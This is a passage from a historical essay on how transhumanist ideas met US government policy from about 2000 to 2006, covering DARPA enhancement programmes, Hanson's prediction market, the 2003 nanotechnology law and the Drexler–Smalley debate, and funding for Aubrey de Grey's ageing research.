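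Warren Robinett, who had designed one of Atari's early video games, came much closer to the Extropians. His chapter on fully understanding the brain includes a passage headed "Download yourself into hardware", which describes running minds the way people now run old video games. *Carried Away with Convergence*, a critical review in The New Atlantis in summer 2003, lists the benefits he expected, including immortality and travel at the speed of light. Robinett concluded "It could be done" after briefly asking whether a person needs a traditional body to be human.

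This is uploading, and it is the clearest example of shared ideas in the report, which two parts of the American government sponsored. However, it comes from one of more than fifty individual contributions. According to the title page, the opinions in the report do not necessarily reflect the government's views, and the editors' list of twenty benefits includes nothing about uploading.

### Drexler's absence

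Eric Drexler was not among the workshop's participants or contributors, and the only Drexler in the index of authors in Roco and Bainbridge's report is an "M. Drexler". Yet the index lists seven pages for Ray Kurzweil, one for the roboticist Hans Moravec and one for Robert Freitas, who designed medical nanorobots on paper. So the contributors were willing to cite people whose forecasts were at least as bold as Drexler's.

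Drexler's standing among scientists was already uncertain. The 1999 profile in MIT Technology Review describes a Foresight conference with about 300 registered participants and a Nobel laureate, Steven Chu, as the main speaker, and raises the question of whether the growing field would leave Drexler behind. Drexler complained that more fashionable work in biotechnology, materials and microelectronics was drawing resources away from molecular machines.

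The government held a large meeting on nanotechnology and human enhancement without Eric Drexler, the person who had made "nanotechnology" famous. We can't tell from the participant list whether the organisers left him out or he had other plans. Either way, anyone who presents the workshop as evidence of official support for molecular manufacturing has to explain his absence.

### What DARPA was paying for

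Michael Goldblatt of DARPA described the agency's programmes. He wrote that the human had become "the weakest link" because so much technology had entered the battlefield. The comparison with transhumanist aims in the last column of the table below is not Goldblatt's.

| Programme | What DARPA wanted | Closest transhumanist aim |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic Engineering | Blood products, cells and tissues that could survive stress or storage and recover | Cryonics |
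| Exoskeletons | Powered suits to carry a soldier's load of more than 120 pounds | Stronger bodies |
| Augmented Cognition | One person doing work that took three or more | Greater intelligence |
| Continuous Assisted Performance | Soldiers who could think clearly for at least 96 hours without sleep, and perhaps more than 168 | Freedom from sleep |
| Brain-Machine Interface | Machines that take commands from the brain and send signals back | Joining minds to computers |

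Researchers in the sleep programme planned four approaches. They would try to prevent the changes that sleep loss causes in the brain's receptors, look for a drug that triggers whatever sleep does to reset the brain, and encourage the growth of new nerve cells. They would also study people who cope unusually well without sleep, in case others could learn their methods. The animal tests used dolphins, which sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

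This almost matches the invented example of shared ideas in section one, but the two sides would value success differently. A soldier who stays awake for a week gains about 56 waking hours, assuming eight hours of sleep a night, and can sleep afterwards. Someone with 45 years left to live who never needed to sleep again would gain 15 years of waking time. DARPA could consider its programme a success without coming close to the second result.

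The defence officials disagreed about sleep. Goldblatt expected his programme to produce several candidate drugs, while the panel wanted to compensate for lost sleep without drugs. Delores Etter of the US Naval Academy described a wrist monitor that used a soldier's recorded movements to estimate how much they had slept and predict how well they would perform. Commanders could use it to plan rest, on the assumption that soldiers would still need it.

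The metabolic programme was the closest to cryonics. Goldblatt's illustrations include a blood clot made with human platelets that had been freeze-dried and restored, and an embryonic stem cell that had been air-dried. A cryonicist could fairly take some encouragement from seeing living cells stop and start again. But platelets can still stop bleeding after a doctor throws away the ones that failed, while a person might be lost if a large share of their brain cells failed.

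The brain-machine programme had a similarly limited aim. Researchers wanted to read the signals behind movement from an area of the brain half a millimetre across, without surgery, and to give the user a sense of what the machine was doing. A pilot could fly an aircraft by thought long before anyone knew how to scan an entire brain, which uploading would require.

DARPA did not obviously need transhumanists to come up with these ideas. Soldiers get tired, carry too much, bleed and have more information than they can handle, and armies were already giving them amphetamines in the Second World War. Evidence that transhumanists influenced the programmes would be something like a manager citing their writing, or a proposal that appeared on the Extropians' mailing list before it reached the agency. Goldblatt's list also has no programme against ageing, which mattered more to many transhumanists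 than any of the five it includes. DARPA was trying to help soldiers survive battle, and most combat soldiers are young.

Goldblatt didn't say who received the money, and nobody seems to have reported a DARPA grant to any of the six nonprofits in these years. The Singularity Institute was struggling to pay one salary in 2004, so it can't have had a large grant.

### Robin Hanson and the Policy Analysis Market

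Robin Hanson, an Extropian economist at George Mason University in Virginia, helped design a betting market for DARPA in the early 2000s. A decade earlier, he had described in *Extropy* magazine how such markets could settle scientific and political questions.

Such *prediction markets* are designed to collect information. A contract might pay $1 if a country's economy shrinks this year. If it trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 30 per cent. Somebody with good reason to think the chance is 50 per cent can expect to make 20 cents on each contract, so they buy, and the price rises. Traders earn money by revealing what they know and lose money when they are wrong, while committee members less often face such incentives.

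According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, the first push came from a government official, Michael Foster, who ran the NSF's research programme on quantum computing. In 2000 Foster persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets, starting in 2001. Hanson told a reporter for Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) that he then created the basic concept for the Policy Analysis Market and assembled the team that answered DARPA's call for proposals. The team included Net Exchange, the San Diego company that built the market.

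Hanson said the market would focus on large matters in the Middle East, such as a country's economy, the growth of its armed forces and the effect on American casualties. According to Nextgov, traders could also have bet on whether somebody would assassinate the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. After the public heard about the project in late July 2003, protests in Congress and elsewhere led DARPA to drop it within a day. *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), DARPA's press release of 29 July, gave the project's purpose as using futures markets "to predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks", which made terrorism sound much more central than it was in Hanson's account.

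A critic could object that bets on death were repugnant and that someone planning an attack might profit from one. Low limits on each bet would leave an attacker little to gain, but they would also give honest experts, whom the market needed, less reason to take part. A suspicious trade might also warn the authorities, if they could tell it from an ordinary guess. DARPA cancelled the market before anyone could learn how serious these problems were.

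The futures market also came at a bad time. Robert Looney, an economist at the Naval Postgraduate School, recalls that Congress had already moved that year to scale back another DARPA programme, Terrorism Information Awareness, which would have searched commercial databases holding information on millions of Americans. In November, Route Fifty's *Terrorism futures market gets second lease on life* (2003) reported that Net Exchange planned to open the market on its own the following spring.

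The connection involved money as well as people. In the summer of 2003 DARPA awarded $100,000 each to about half a dozen teams for related research, including Hanson's team at George Mason. The new teams had spent little of their awards by the time of the cancellation. Foster had asked for another $8 million but had not received it.

DARPA put some money into prediction markets, an idea Hanson had promoted among Extropians, but not into cryonics or superintelligence. But the money went to a university team for work on forecasting. DARPA could have chosen the same team even if Hanson had never heard of the Extropians, since he was one of the few economists who had worked on such markets for years.

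### Ray Kurzweil and the Army

Kurzweil moved more easily than most futurists between transhumanists, business and government. He had made a fortune from speech recognition and other inventions, and in March 2000 he received the National Medal of Technology at the White House. SourceWatch's *Ray Kurzweil* lists him as a former adviser to the Extropy Institute, and by early 2002 the Foresight Institute had announced him as a new adviser.

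Reason's *More More More* describes his speech at Foresight's 2000 conference in Bethesda, a suburb of Washington. He said that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the next 20 to 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. Twenty-five years would be enough if progress ran at twice the old rate for the first decade, four times for the second and eight times for the last five years (20 + 40 + 40). If the rate instead rose smoothly from the old level, 25 years would bring only about 67 years' worth.

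Some accounts also say Kurzweil was a science adviser to the US Army. His *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2004, doesn't list the post, though it mentions his company's advice to the nanotechnology firm Zyvex and his former membership of a university committee on adult literacy. Someone who included that committee would probably have included the Army, so he may not yet have had the post when he wrote the list. If he took it later, it would be stronger evidence of shared people than a conference speech, because the Army would have chosen him for continuing advice. But it wouldn't show whether the Army believed his forecasts.

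### Criticism of the report, and what became of it

The editors of The New Atlantis, an American journal sceptical of technological enthusiasm, thought the report read like a 1950s magazine article about the wonders of the year 2000. They mocked a contributor's verse that begins, "If the Cognitive Scientists can think it / The Nano people can build it". They also questioned why the report needed thirty-odd pages on weapons if the century was supposed to end in world peace.

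They were right about much of the tone. Early versions even warned that the world was unstable and that people might become "victims of unpredictable catastrophe" if they did not boldly choose a direction. Roco and Bainbridge removed this from later versions. But the editors' complaint that the contributors simply assumed technology would improve human lives was not true of all of them. Connolly spent much of her chapter on what might go wrong inside a patient, and Fainberg doubted several of his own suggestions.

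Their more serious charge was that the contributors mentioned ethics without taking it seriously. Roco and Bainbridge recommended funding research on the effects on society and having a government body watch for harm. They said much less about whether anyone should refuse to build some of these technologies. A soldier under orders may have little choice about taking a drug that prevents sleep, though the editors put individual choice "at the core" of their plans.

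The workshop's main recommendation was to make improving human performance through converging technologies a national research priority. The panel on human thought gave highest priority to a "Human Cognome Project" to work out the structure and functions of the mind and how to enhance them. Neither seems to have become a federal programme in the form the workshop proposed. DARPA had started its programmes before the report came out, so its work did not depend on either proposal.

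The twenty years that Roco and Bainbridge had in mind ended in 2022. By then, surgeons had implanted experimental brain interfaces in a small number of patients, mostly people with paralysis. Researchers had not eliminated soldiers' need for sleep.

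## 2000 to 2004: politicians, the nanotechnology law and the rejection of molecular manufacturing

On 21 January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in a speech at the California Institute of Technology, where Richard Feynman had given his 1959 talk on tiny machines. Clinton asked Congress for about $500 million for the following year, almost twice what federal agencies were spending on nanotechnology. Mihail Roco, later an editor of the converging-technologies report, had proposed the initiative to the White House in 1999. In a passage quoted in *National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI)*, Clinton said that some of the goals might take twenty years or more and that this was "precisely why there is an important role for the federal government".

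Clinton's examples were materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could store all the information in the Library of Congress, and tests that could detect a tumour of only a few cells. None of them needed Drexler's assemblers. Officials usually defined nanotechnology by size, as work on structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, while Drexler defined it by method. Improving a sunscreen with very small particles met the official definition. The initiative could therefore grow quickly without the government deciding whether Drexler was right, and by 2003 agencies were spending over $800 million a year.

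### What Newt Gingrich wanted

Gingrich had ties to both the space activists and the new nanotechnology companies. In 1981, as a congressman, he introduced a bill setting out how space settlements could govern themselves and become states. Jerry Pournelle, who organised the Citizens' Advisory Council, wrote the preface to Gingrich's 1984 book *Window of Opportunity*. By 2002 Gingrich had left Congress and was honorary chairman of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. KurzweilAI's *Gingrich and Kurzweil* (2002) describes a press conference that he and Ray Kurzweil gave at the alliance's New York conference that May. Gingrich said that nanotechnology and related technologies could end poverty and clean up the mess left by older industries, but warned that someone might engineer a virus able to kill every human.

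In his chapter of the converging-technologies report, Gingrich argued that a major technology progresses along an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. He thought computing and communications were still early in one such curve, and that a second, for nanotechnology, biology and information together, was just starting. He called the period in which the two overlapped the "Age of Transitions", and expected it to bring much faster change than most planners assumed. He predicted that costs would fall and customers would demand more, so schools, hospitals and government departments would have to reorganise. He also wanted much more public money for science.

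This is similar to what the Extropians believed, except that an S-curve levels off. Gingrich predicted a very large industrial revolution, while Vernor Vinge predicted that people would stop being the ones who made the inventions. Gingrich did use some of Drexler's imagery. In one passage, he put nanotechnology about twenty years away and asked readers to imagine drinking three million "molecular rotor rooters" with their orange juice to clean out their arteries. A supporter sent the passage to the Foresight Institute, which posted it as *Newt says 20 years to nanotech*.

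Robert Bradbury recommended the chapter to the Extropians' list in August 2002. In *POLITICS*, Bradbury (2002) thought Gingrich got some technical details wrong but might well be right about politics. Gingrich believed that political speech was losing its influence, and Bradbury suggested that the list's busiest posters ask themselves whether their own political speech contributed anything to innovation.

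### The hearing of April 2003

On 9 April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology, while considering a bill to give the initiative a permanent legal basis. In a briefing, the committee's staff mentioned Bill Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a recent novel about murderous swarms of tiny robots. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman, said he did not share the fear of "gray goo", self-copying machines that would consume everything around them.

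Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, distinguished the two meanings of nanotechnology in her testimony to the House Committee on Science. According to the committee's transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), she showed the members designs for a molecular gear and the tip of a robotic arm, and admitted that nobody could build either. She asked for one addition to the bill, a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would present their technical cases to unbiased physicists.

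Like Ralph Merkle, Peterson opposed a ban. She argued in her written statement that failing to develop the technology "would amount to unilateral disarmament". She also thought it would be safer to start soon, because in 2003 a project to build molecular machines would have to be large, so other governments could watch it. As ordinary laboratory tools improved, a smaller group could do the same work somewhere harder to monitor. She cited estimates that a focused project would take 10 to 15 years. Her argument for starting early holds only if other countries were likely to develop the technology eventually without American help. Otherwise, the project itself would create the danger it was supposed to control.

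Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, disagreed about priorities. She pointed out that none of the initiative's official technical goals involved self-replicating machines, and that most academic researchers saw serious problems with the idea. Manufacturers were already putting very small particles into cosmetics, and scientists knew little about what these did inside the body. Peterson agreed that this research needed more money. But she said she "could go do something else" if she ever found a substantive technical argument against molecular manufacturing, and that she had not found one in more than twenty years of looking.

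Kurzweil worried less about the particles than about self-replication, which he called "the source of the greatest danger in the world". He also thought it was unavoidable, because machines the size of molecules could not make anything large unless there were enormous numbers of them. He was reassured that programmers had learned to contain computer viruses. Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objected that a computer virus stays inside computers, while a machine released into the environment could reach people's bodies and might be impossible to recall.

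In his written *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) calculated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, so that most of it would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. At that rate, a part 130 nanometres wide in 2003 would be about 23 nanometres wide in 2013 and 4 in 2023, and it would meet the official definition of nanotechnology long before 2023. His forecast about size could therefore prove correct even if nobody ever built an assembler.

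Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, was more interested in new kinds of minds. He told the witnesses that "intelligence is the most explosive thing in the universe", and asked how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029, Peterson said 25 to 30, and Colvin said 45. These forecasts deserve little weight, since Sherman had asked for a number "longer than anyone will hold you to account for". Winner said he hoped it would never happen, and asked why the public should pay to produce "an eventual race of post-humans". Peterson was surprised that the question had come up, and said that a picture of the world thirty years ahead might be wrong if it sounded like science fiction, but was "definitely wrong" if it didn't.

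The subject had come up in the House before. The Congressional Record for 2000 contains a speech about the need to prepare for the day when "engineered intelligence either approaches or surpasses our own".

### What Congress asked for

The committee approved the bill on 1 May. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reports that Sherman won an amendment adding the "possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to the social questions that researchers should study. He lost another that would have reserved 5 per cent of the research budget for such studies, or about $118 million of the bill's $2.36 billion over three years. Colvin had raised that idea at the hearing.

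Peterson also got what she wanted at first. The *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, the version that the committee sent to the full House, included a section headed "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". It would have required the National Academy of Sciences to identify the main technical barriers and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was possible. If it was, the academy would have had to estimate when it could be achieved and recommend a research programme.

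The House passed the bill on 7 May, but President George W. Bush signed a different version, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, on 3 December.

| Subject | House committee's bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Study of molecular manufacturing, with dates and a research agenda if feasible | One-time study of "molecular self-assembly" |
| Machine minds | "nonhuman intelligence" | "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |
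| Improved human minds | "human brain extenders" | "the enhancement of human intelligence" |
| Self-replicating machines | Study of the need for safety standards | Study of the need for safety standards |
| Money authorised | $2.36 billion over three years | $3.68 billion over four years |

In *self-assembly*, molecules arrange themselves into a structure on their own, as soap molecules do when they form a film. Chemists had been doing this for decades, so no study was needed to find out whether it was possible. Oddly, Congress still wanted advice on safety standards for self-replicating machines, but no longer asked directly whether anyone could build the kind Drexler had in mind.

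The NanoBusiness Alliance had lobbied for the change. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern 2003) collected reactions from both sides, including an account by the alliance's executive vice president, Nathan Tinker. He said its leaders had told the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, that the study was troublesome. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies that could reach the market within about 15 years. The alliance's executive director, Mark Modzelewski, mocked the idea that "some devious cabal" had removed molecular manufacturing from the bill. Both men could be right, because asking a senator's staff to drop a section is ordinary lobbying. Tinker's account fits the timing and the result, although lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence.

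Modzelewski did not expect the study to help Drexler. In *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, the Foresight Institute quoted him as saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Some sceptics would have preferred the original study. The institute's *tnt weekly deletion of mnt study from nano bill is a farce* (2003) excerpted an industry newsletter that had seen it as a fair chance for Drexler's supporters to make their case or stop talking. Adam Keiper, of the conservative think tank that published The New Atlantis, also wanted Congress to restore it. He argued that if Drexler was wrong, a study could show that and everyone could relax.

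Gingrich was enthusiastic about the idea of molecular machines in people's arteries, but the alliance that had made him its honorary chairman lobbied against investigating whether such machines were possible. Someone who knew only about his title might have wrongly guessed that the alliance supported Drexler.

The movement had more success with artificial intelligence, at least in the text of the law. The law now required US officials to consider AI that exceeds human capacity, about 25 years before the earliest date any of the witnesses had given for such a machine. But Congress set aside no money for this work.

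There is no sign that Sherman belonged to a transhumanist group, but he had read some of Kurzweil's forecasts, so the link is one of shared ideas. He was still interested in the subject in June 2026, when his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed that Congress urge the government to work with AI companies on research to stop AI systems from developing "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" or goals of their own.

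### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice, had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He was one of the initiative's best-known supporters. He thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible and made his case in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He and Drexler then argued in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published on 1 December 2003, two days before Bush signed the Act.

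Smalley first calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ of them, the number in 12 grams of carbon. Assemblers would therefore be useless for making ordinary objects unless they could build more assemblers. Drexler had said much the same in 1986, so their disagreement was about whether even one assembler could work.

Smalley called one of his objections the "fat fingers" problem. When a chemical bond forms, perhaps five to fifteen nearby atoms affect the outcome. Smalley argued that to control the reaction fully, a machine would have to hold every one of them, which would take many tiny arms. Because the arms would also be made of atoms, they could not all fit into a space about a nanometre across.

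Drexler replied that he had never proposed such arms. In his design, a single arm brings one reactive molecule to one spot on a solid object, where existing bonds already hold the other atoms in place. A ribosome joins amino acids in the right order without a finger for each atom. This answers the objection as Smalley stated it, but chemists would still have to work out for each reaction whether one arm would be enough.

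The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the arm and not come off. Drexler's side answered that designers could choose reactions in which the atom or molecule bonds more strongly to the object than to the tool. An experiment in 1999 gave this some support. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee, at Cornell University, used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to pick up single molecules of carbon monoxide and bond them to single iron atoms. But they did this with only one kind of molecule, on a very cold metal surface, and Drexler needed a whole set of reactions reliable enough to build a machine.

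In the 2003 letters, Smalley responded to Drexler's comparison of assemblers with ribosomes. He argued that if assemblers worked like ribosomes and enzymes, they would need water, and living things that depend on water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Without water, he said, assemblers would rely on chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would work dry, with machinery that kept molecules apart until they were supposed to react.

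Smalley was wrong that enzymes need water around them, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents. But his larger point still holds, since an enzyme in a solvent can't build diamond. He also doubted that pushing two molecules together would be enough to make them react as intended. Drexler referred him to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. Smalley ended with an accusation unrelated to the chemistry, that Drexler and his circle had "scared our children" with stories about self-copying robots.

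Smalley had the harder case to make, because proving that assemblers are impossible meant ruling out every design. His best-known objections mostly ruled out a design that Drexler was not advocating. But the government did not need such proof to fund other research. Drexler had calculations but no working machine, or any part of one, and a cautious official could reasonably have preferred research that was already producing results.

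### The review of 2006

The National Academies took on the studies that Congress had ordered, and their research arm, the National Research Council, published the results in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. The committee could have reported only that self-assembly works, but it chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well, so Peterson got a version of her review after all.

The committee concluded that people could calculate how such systems might perform, but could not yet predict with confidence which reactions they would carry out, how fast and efficiently they would run, or how many errors they would make. It also found that no one could say which line of research was most likely to lead to them, and recommended funding experiments that would link the theory to demonstrable results.

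The factory's output depends heavily on how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a machine part takes a million separate steps to build, and one wrong step ruins it. If one step in ten million goes wrong, about 90 per cent of the parts will work. If one in a million goes wrong, about 37 per cent will, and if one in a hundred thousand does, only about one part in 22,000 will. Two experts who agreed about everything except the error rate could therefore disagree about whether the factory was worth building, and in 2006 nobody had measured that rate.

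The committee had rejected Smalley's certainty as well as Drexler's, concluding that it could not yet tell who was right. In practice, this helped Smalley's side more, because Drexler's supporters were asking for a large new programme. Peterson had told Congress in 2003 that nobody would fund such a programme until experts agreed that it was feasible.

### Where the money went

The Act authorised the sums, but Congress still had to vote the money each year. The NSF had the largest share, at about 47 per cent, followed by the Department of Energy with 40 per cent. Most of the work was ordinary chemistry, physics and materials science. The Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) illustrates this, because members used the May debate to praise laboratories in their own districts. Researchers in upstate New York were mixing ceramic particles into plastics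 to strengthen them, and filtering water through carbon nanotubes. A university in Illinois had developed sensors to detect corrosion in bridges.

At least eight members cited an NSF forecast that nanotechnology would be a trillion-dollar market in little more than a decade. The NSF stood to receive more of the money than any other agency. Phillip Bond, the commerce official who had spoken at the converging-technologies workshop, called the Act "historic", according to Government Executive's *Nanotechnology bill called 'historic'* (2003). Modzelewski said that no vote in Congress in the past decade would have a greater effect on the next hundred years.

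The debate also touched on some of the movement's other hopes. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, told the House that within thirty years the average American might live to 120, partly because of "small rockets" that would travel through the blood. Sherman said that new forms of intelligence might become our protectors or our competitors, or might regard us as pets. Neither man proposed funding research on ageing or safe AI, and the bill would probably have passed just as easily without their remarks.

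In 2023 the president's science advisers recommended ending or substantially rewriting the Act. Their reason was that the initiative had succeeded, since nanotechnology was by then well established in government and industry (PCAST, 2023). This was true by the official definition of nanotechnology, but nobody had built a general-purpose assembler.

### Whether this pushed the movement towards AI and ageing

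Transhumanists were already working on AI and ageing before the government rejected molecular manufacturing, so the rejection probably wasn't what turned them to these subjects. Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians to concentrate on AI in the 1990s, and the Singularity Institute was three years old when Bush signed the nanotechnology Act. David Gobel and Aubrey de Grey had begun their work on ageing before the National Research Council reported.

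Practical differences between the fields probably mattered more. A programmer with a computer could at least try to write an AI, and a biologist could test a treatment for ageing on mice. Anyone who wanted to build an assembler needed expensive microscopes and years of work on reactions that might lead nowhere, and would have had nothing to show donors in the meantime. Yudkowsky's argument also gave people a reason to leave nanotechnology for later, since a superintelligence could work out how to build the machines.

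These differences are the best reason to think the rejection had some effect. Molecular manufacturing depended on laboratories more than AI did, so a lack of grants would hurt it more. A young chemist who wanted a career could see that working on Drexler's ideas would not help. If Congress had paid for a serious programme in 2003, some of the people and donors who later supported AI might have stayed with nanotechnology. The rejection did not start the move away from the field, but it may have made it harder to win people back.

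Work on molecular manufacturing continued. In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, a large research contractor, published a plan for developing it in stages. In 2008 a British research council gave more than £1.5 million to Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had publicly questioned Drexler's ideas, to test some of the reactions that Drexler's supporters had proposed.

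### The President's Council on Bioethics

Unlike Smalley, who thought the technology would not work, other opponents feared that some of it would. In November 2001 Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. Its report *Beyond Therapy*, published in October 2003, examined the use of medicine to produce better children, improve performance, lengthen life and lift mood, rather than to treat disease.

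The council gave several reasons to be wary of much longer lives. People who know that their time is limited have a reason to marry, have children and finish their work, and might put these things off if they expected to live for centuries. Older people might keep the best jobs for longer, and a society with few young people might become less open to new ideas. The council also worried that an athlete who won because of a drug would have less claim to the achievement.

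Transhumanists answered that the argument about ageing would also have counted against past increases in lifespan. Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 77 in 2000, and few people think this made life less meaningful. But much of the increase came from fewer deaths in childhood. Life expectancy at 65 rose by only about six years, so the increase is weak evidence of what would happen if people lived to 300.

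Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord offered a better reply in 2006, which they called the *reversal test*. If someone thinks longer lives would be bad but doesn't think shorter lives would be good, they believe the present length is close to the best possible, and they ought to explain why. Evolution does not optimize for our happiness, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had produced the ideal lifespan.

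A member of the council could reply that it is no coincidence, because people have built their careers, families and pensions around lives of about this length, so a large change in either direction would do harm. This is a fair answer, but it mainly supports changing slowly. Societies have adjusted to large changes before, and they would have to adjust only once, while every later generation would have the extra years.

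The council proposed no new laws in *Beyond Therapy*, though a majority of its members had recommended a four-year halt to cloning human embryos for research.

### Francis Fukuyama and equality

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on the council, had warned against biotechnology in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and he chose transhumanism.

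His main argument was about equality. He thought liberal societies give people equal rights, despite their differences in intelligence, beauty and strength, because all people share a human essence that matters more than those differences. If some people changed themselves into something superior, they might claim greater rights, and those left behind might have no good answer. He also thought that our good and bad traits depend on each other. Without aggression we could not defend ourselves, and without jealousy we might not feel love, so someone who tried to remove the bad traits could accidentally lose some of the good ones.

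Bostrom replied that same year. He doubted that all humans share a single essence that nothing else could have. More importantly, he argued that equal rights have never depended on equal abilities. A brilliant physicist has the same vote as someone who struggles to read, and societies have become fairer by extending rights to people they used to exclude. They could extend them again, so that posthumans and people who choose to remain as they are both have them.

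Bostrom was right about what equal rights depend on, but Fukuyama was partly predicting how powerful people would behave. Even the most gifted person alive needs other people's work, and a crowd could overpower them. Someone a thousand times more capable might have neither limitation. Ordinary people would then have to rely on the goodwill of the enhanced, even if the argument for equal rights was sound.

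James Hughes, of the World Transhumanist Association, took the danger of inequality more seriously than most Extropians. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he argued that governments should regulate enhancements for safety and help everyone afford them. This would help people in rich countries with public health systems much more than people in countries that could not yet afford vaccines.

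## 2003 to 2011: Peter Thiel and other patrons of research on ageing and AI

After 2003 the US government funded a great deal of nanotechnology, but it had no programme to end ageing or to build a safe superintelligence. The groups that wanted those things relied on donations. Brian Atkins had started the Singularity Institute with money from the internet boom, and by 2004 it was asking supporters to help pay one salary. Peter Thiel, its most famous donor, arrived at the end of 2005. He had co-founded the payments company PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002. Within a year of arriving, he had promised money to both the institute and Aubrey de Grey's research on ageing.

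### Ageing as damage to repair

De Grey worked on artificial intelligence as a computer scientist for several years after college. He later received a PhD in biology from Cambridge for theoretical work, without having trained in a laboratory. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he often calls himself an engineer. His programme is called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), and "senescence" is the biologists' word for ageing.

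De Grey starts from the idea that staying alive damages the body. For example, free radicals, which are highly reactive atoms or molecules, harm the mitochondria that supply a cell with energy. People tolerate such damage for decades and then fall ill. De Grey also wants to deal with links that form between proteins and stiffen the arteries, damage to chromosomes, and waste that collects in and around cells, such as the plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. He also targets senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and release proteins that contribute to inflammation.

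De Grey proposed periodically repairing the damage that builds up in the body with age, using drugs, gene therapy and other treatments, without changing the chemistry that causes it. Biologists who want to slow the damage have to change that chemistry, which nobody understands well, and doctors who treat one disease of old age leave the rest of the damage to accumulate. De Grey compares the body to a vintage car, which can run long past its warranty if the owner keeps maintaining it.

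The benefit of an incomplete set of repairs depends on how the different kinds of damage combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person gains one unit of damage a year and dies at 80 units, and that doctors can repair half of the damage. If both halves count towards the same total, regular repairs let the person live to 160, which gives researchers 80 more years to learn how to repair the rest. But if each half is fatal by itself at 40 units, the half that doctors can't repair still kills the person at age 80, and the repairs add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

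De Grey believes that the first person who will live to 1,000 has most likely been born already. For that to happen, treatments would only have to keep improving faster than the remaining damage built up, much as the Extropians hoped to survive until better technology arrived. A figure of 1,000 is also about what one would expect if people stopped ageing but still had fatal accidents. Someone whose risk of dying stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly that of an American in their twenties, would live another 1,000 years on average and have a 37 per cent chance of living at least that long.

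### The mouse prize and Thiel's pledge

De Grey and the entrepreneur David Gobel ran the Methuselah Foundation from Springfield, Virginia. It offered a prize to scientists who made mice live longer, in the hope that the methods would later work in people. Laboratory mice usually live two or three years, so scientists can test a treatment on them much faster than in people. Donors to a prize don't have to decide in advance which scientist has the best idea. But laboratories have to pay for their research before they can win, so a prize mostly helps those that already have grants. By 2006 the foundation was also paying for SENS research directly.

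That September Thiel pledged $3.5 million for de Grey's research, not for the mouse prize. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) confirms the sum. According to Fight Aging!'s *Longevity Meme Newsletter, September 25 2006* (2006), Thiel would pay $500,000 over three years for pilot projects. He would also add $1 for every $2 that other people gave to SENS research by the end of 2009, up to $3 million, so they would have to give $6 million before he paid the full amount.

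*Gobel, de Grey*, in the local Connection Newspapers, reported that the foundation had nearly $4 million after the pledge and that its founders were "eight times closer" to their dream. These figures count all of Thiel's pledge as money in hand, although most of it depended on other people's donations, and they imply that the foundation had about half a million dollars beforehand. By Fight Aging!'s count, other supporters had pledged more than $3.5 million over the previous three years, so the foundation had probably either spent much of that money or not yet received it.

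These supporters included members of a donors' club called the Three Hundred. Three people joined in the days after Thiel's announcement and pledged about $300,000 in total, $250,000 of it from one member. The newsletter's founder, a campaigner for longer lives, told readers that raising the $6 million would put SENS on a par with a new, privately funded group of laboratories studying the biology of ageing. He thought scientists with that much money could influence how others spent billions.

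De Grey gave far more than Thiel promised. He inherited $16.5 million from his mother, who had invested in property, and put $13 million of it into SENS. In 2009 he founded a separate nonprofit for the research, and its budget later reached about $4 million a year. He told Smithsonian Magazine that the budget should have been $4 billion.

Other rich people were giving much larger sums to less radical work. Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, gave more than $430 million to research on ageing, according to the Star Tribune, which is over 120 times Thiel's full pledge. Ellison has said that death never made any sense to him, a feeling similar to the transhumanists', but he gave his money elsewhere.

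### How biologists judged the programme

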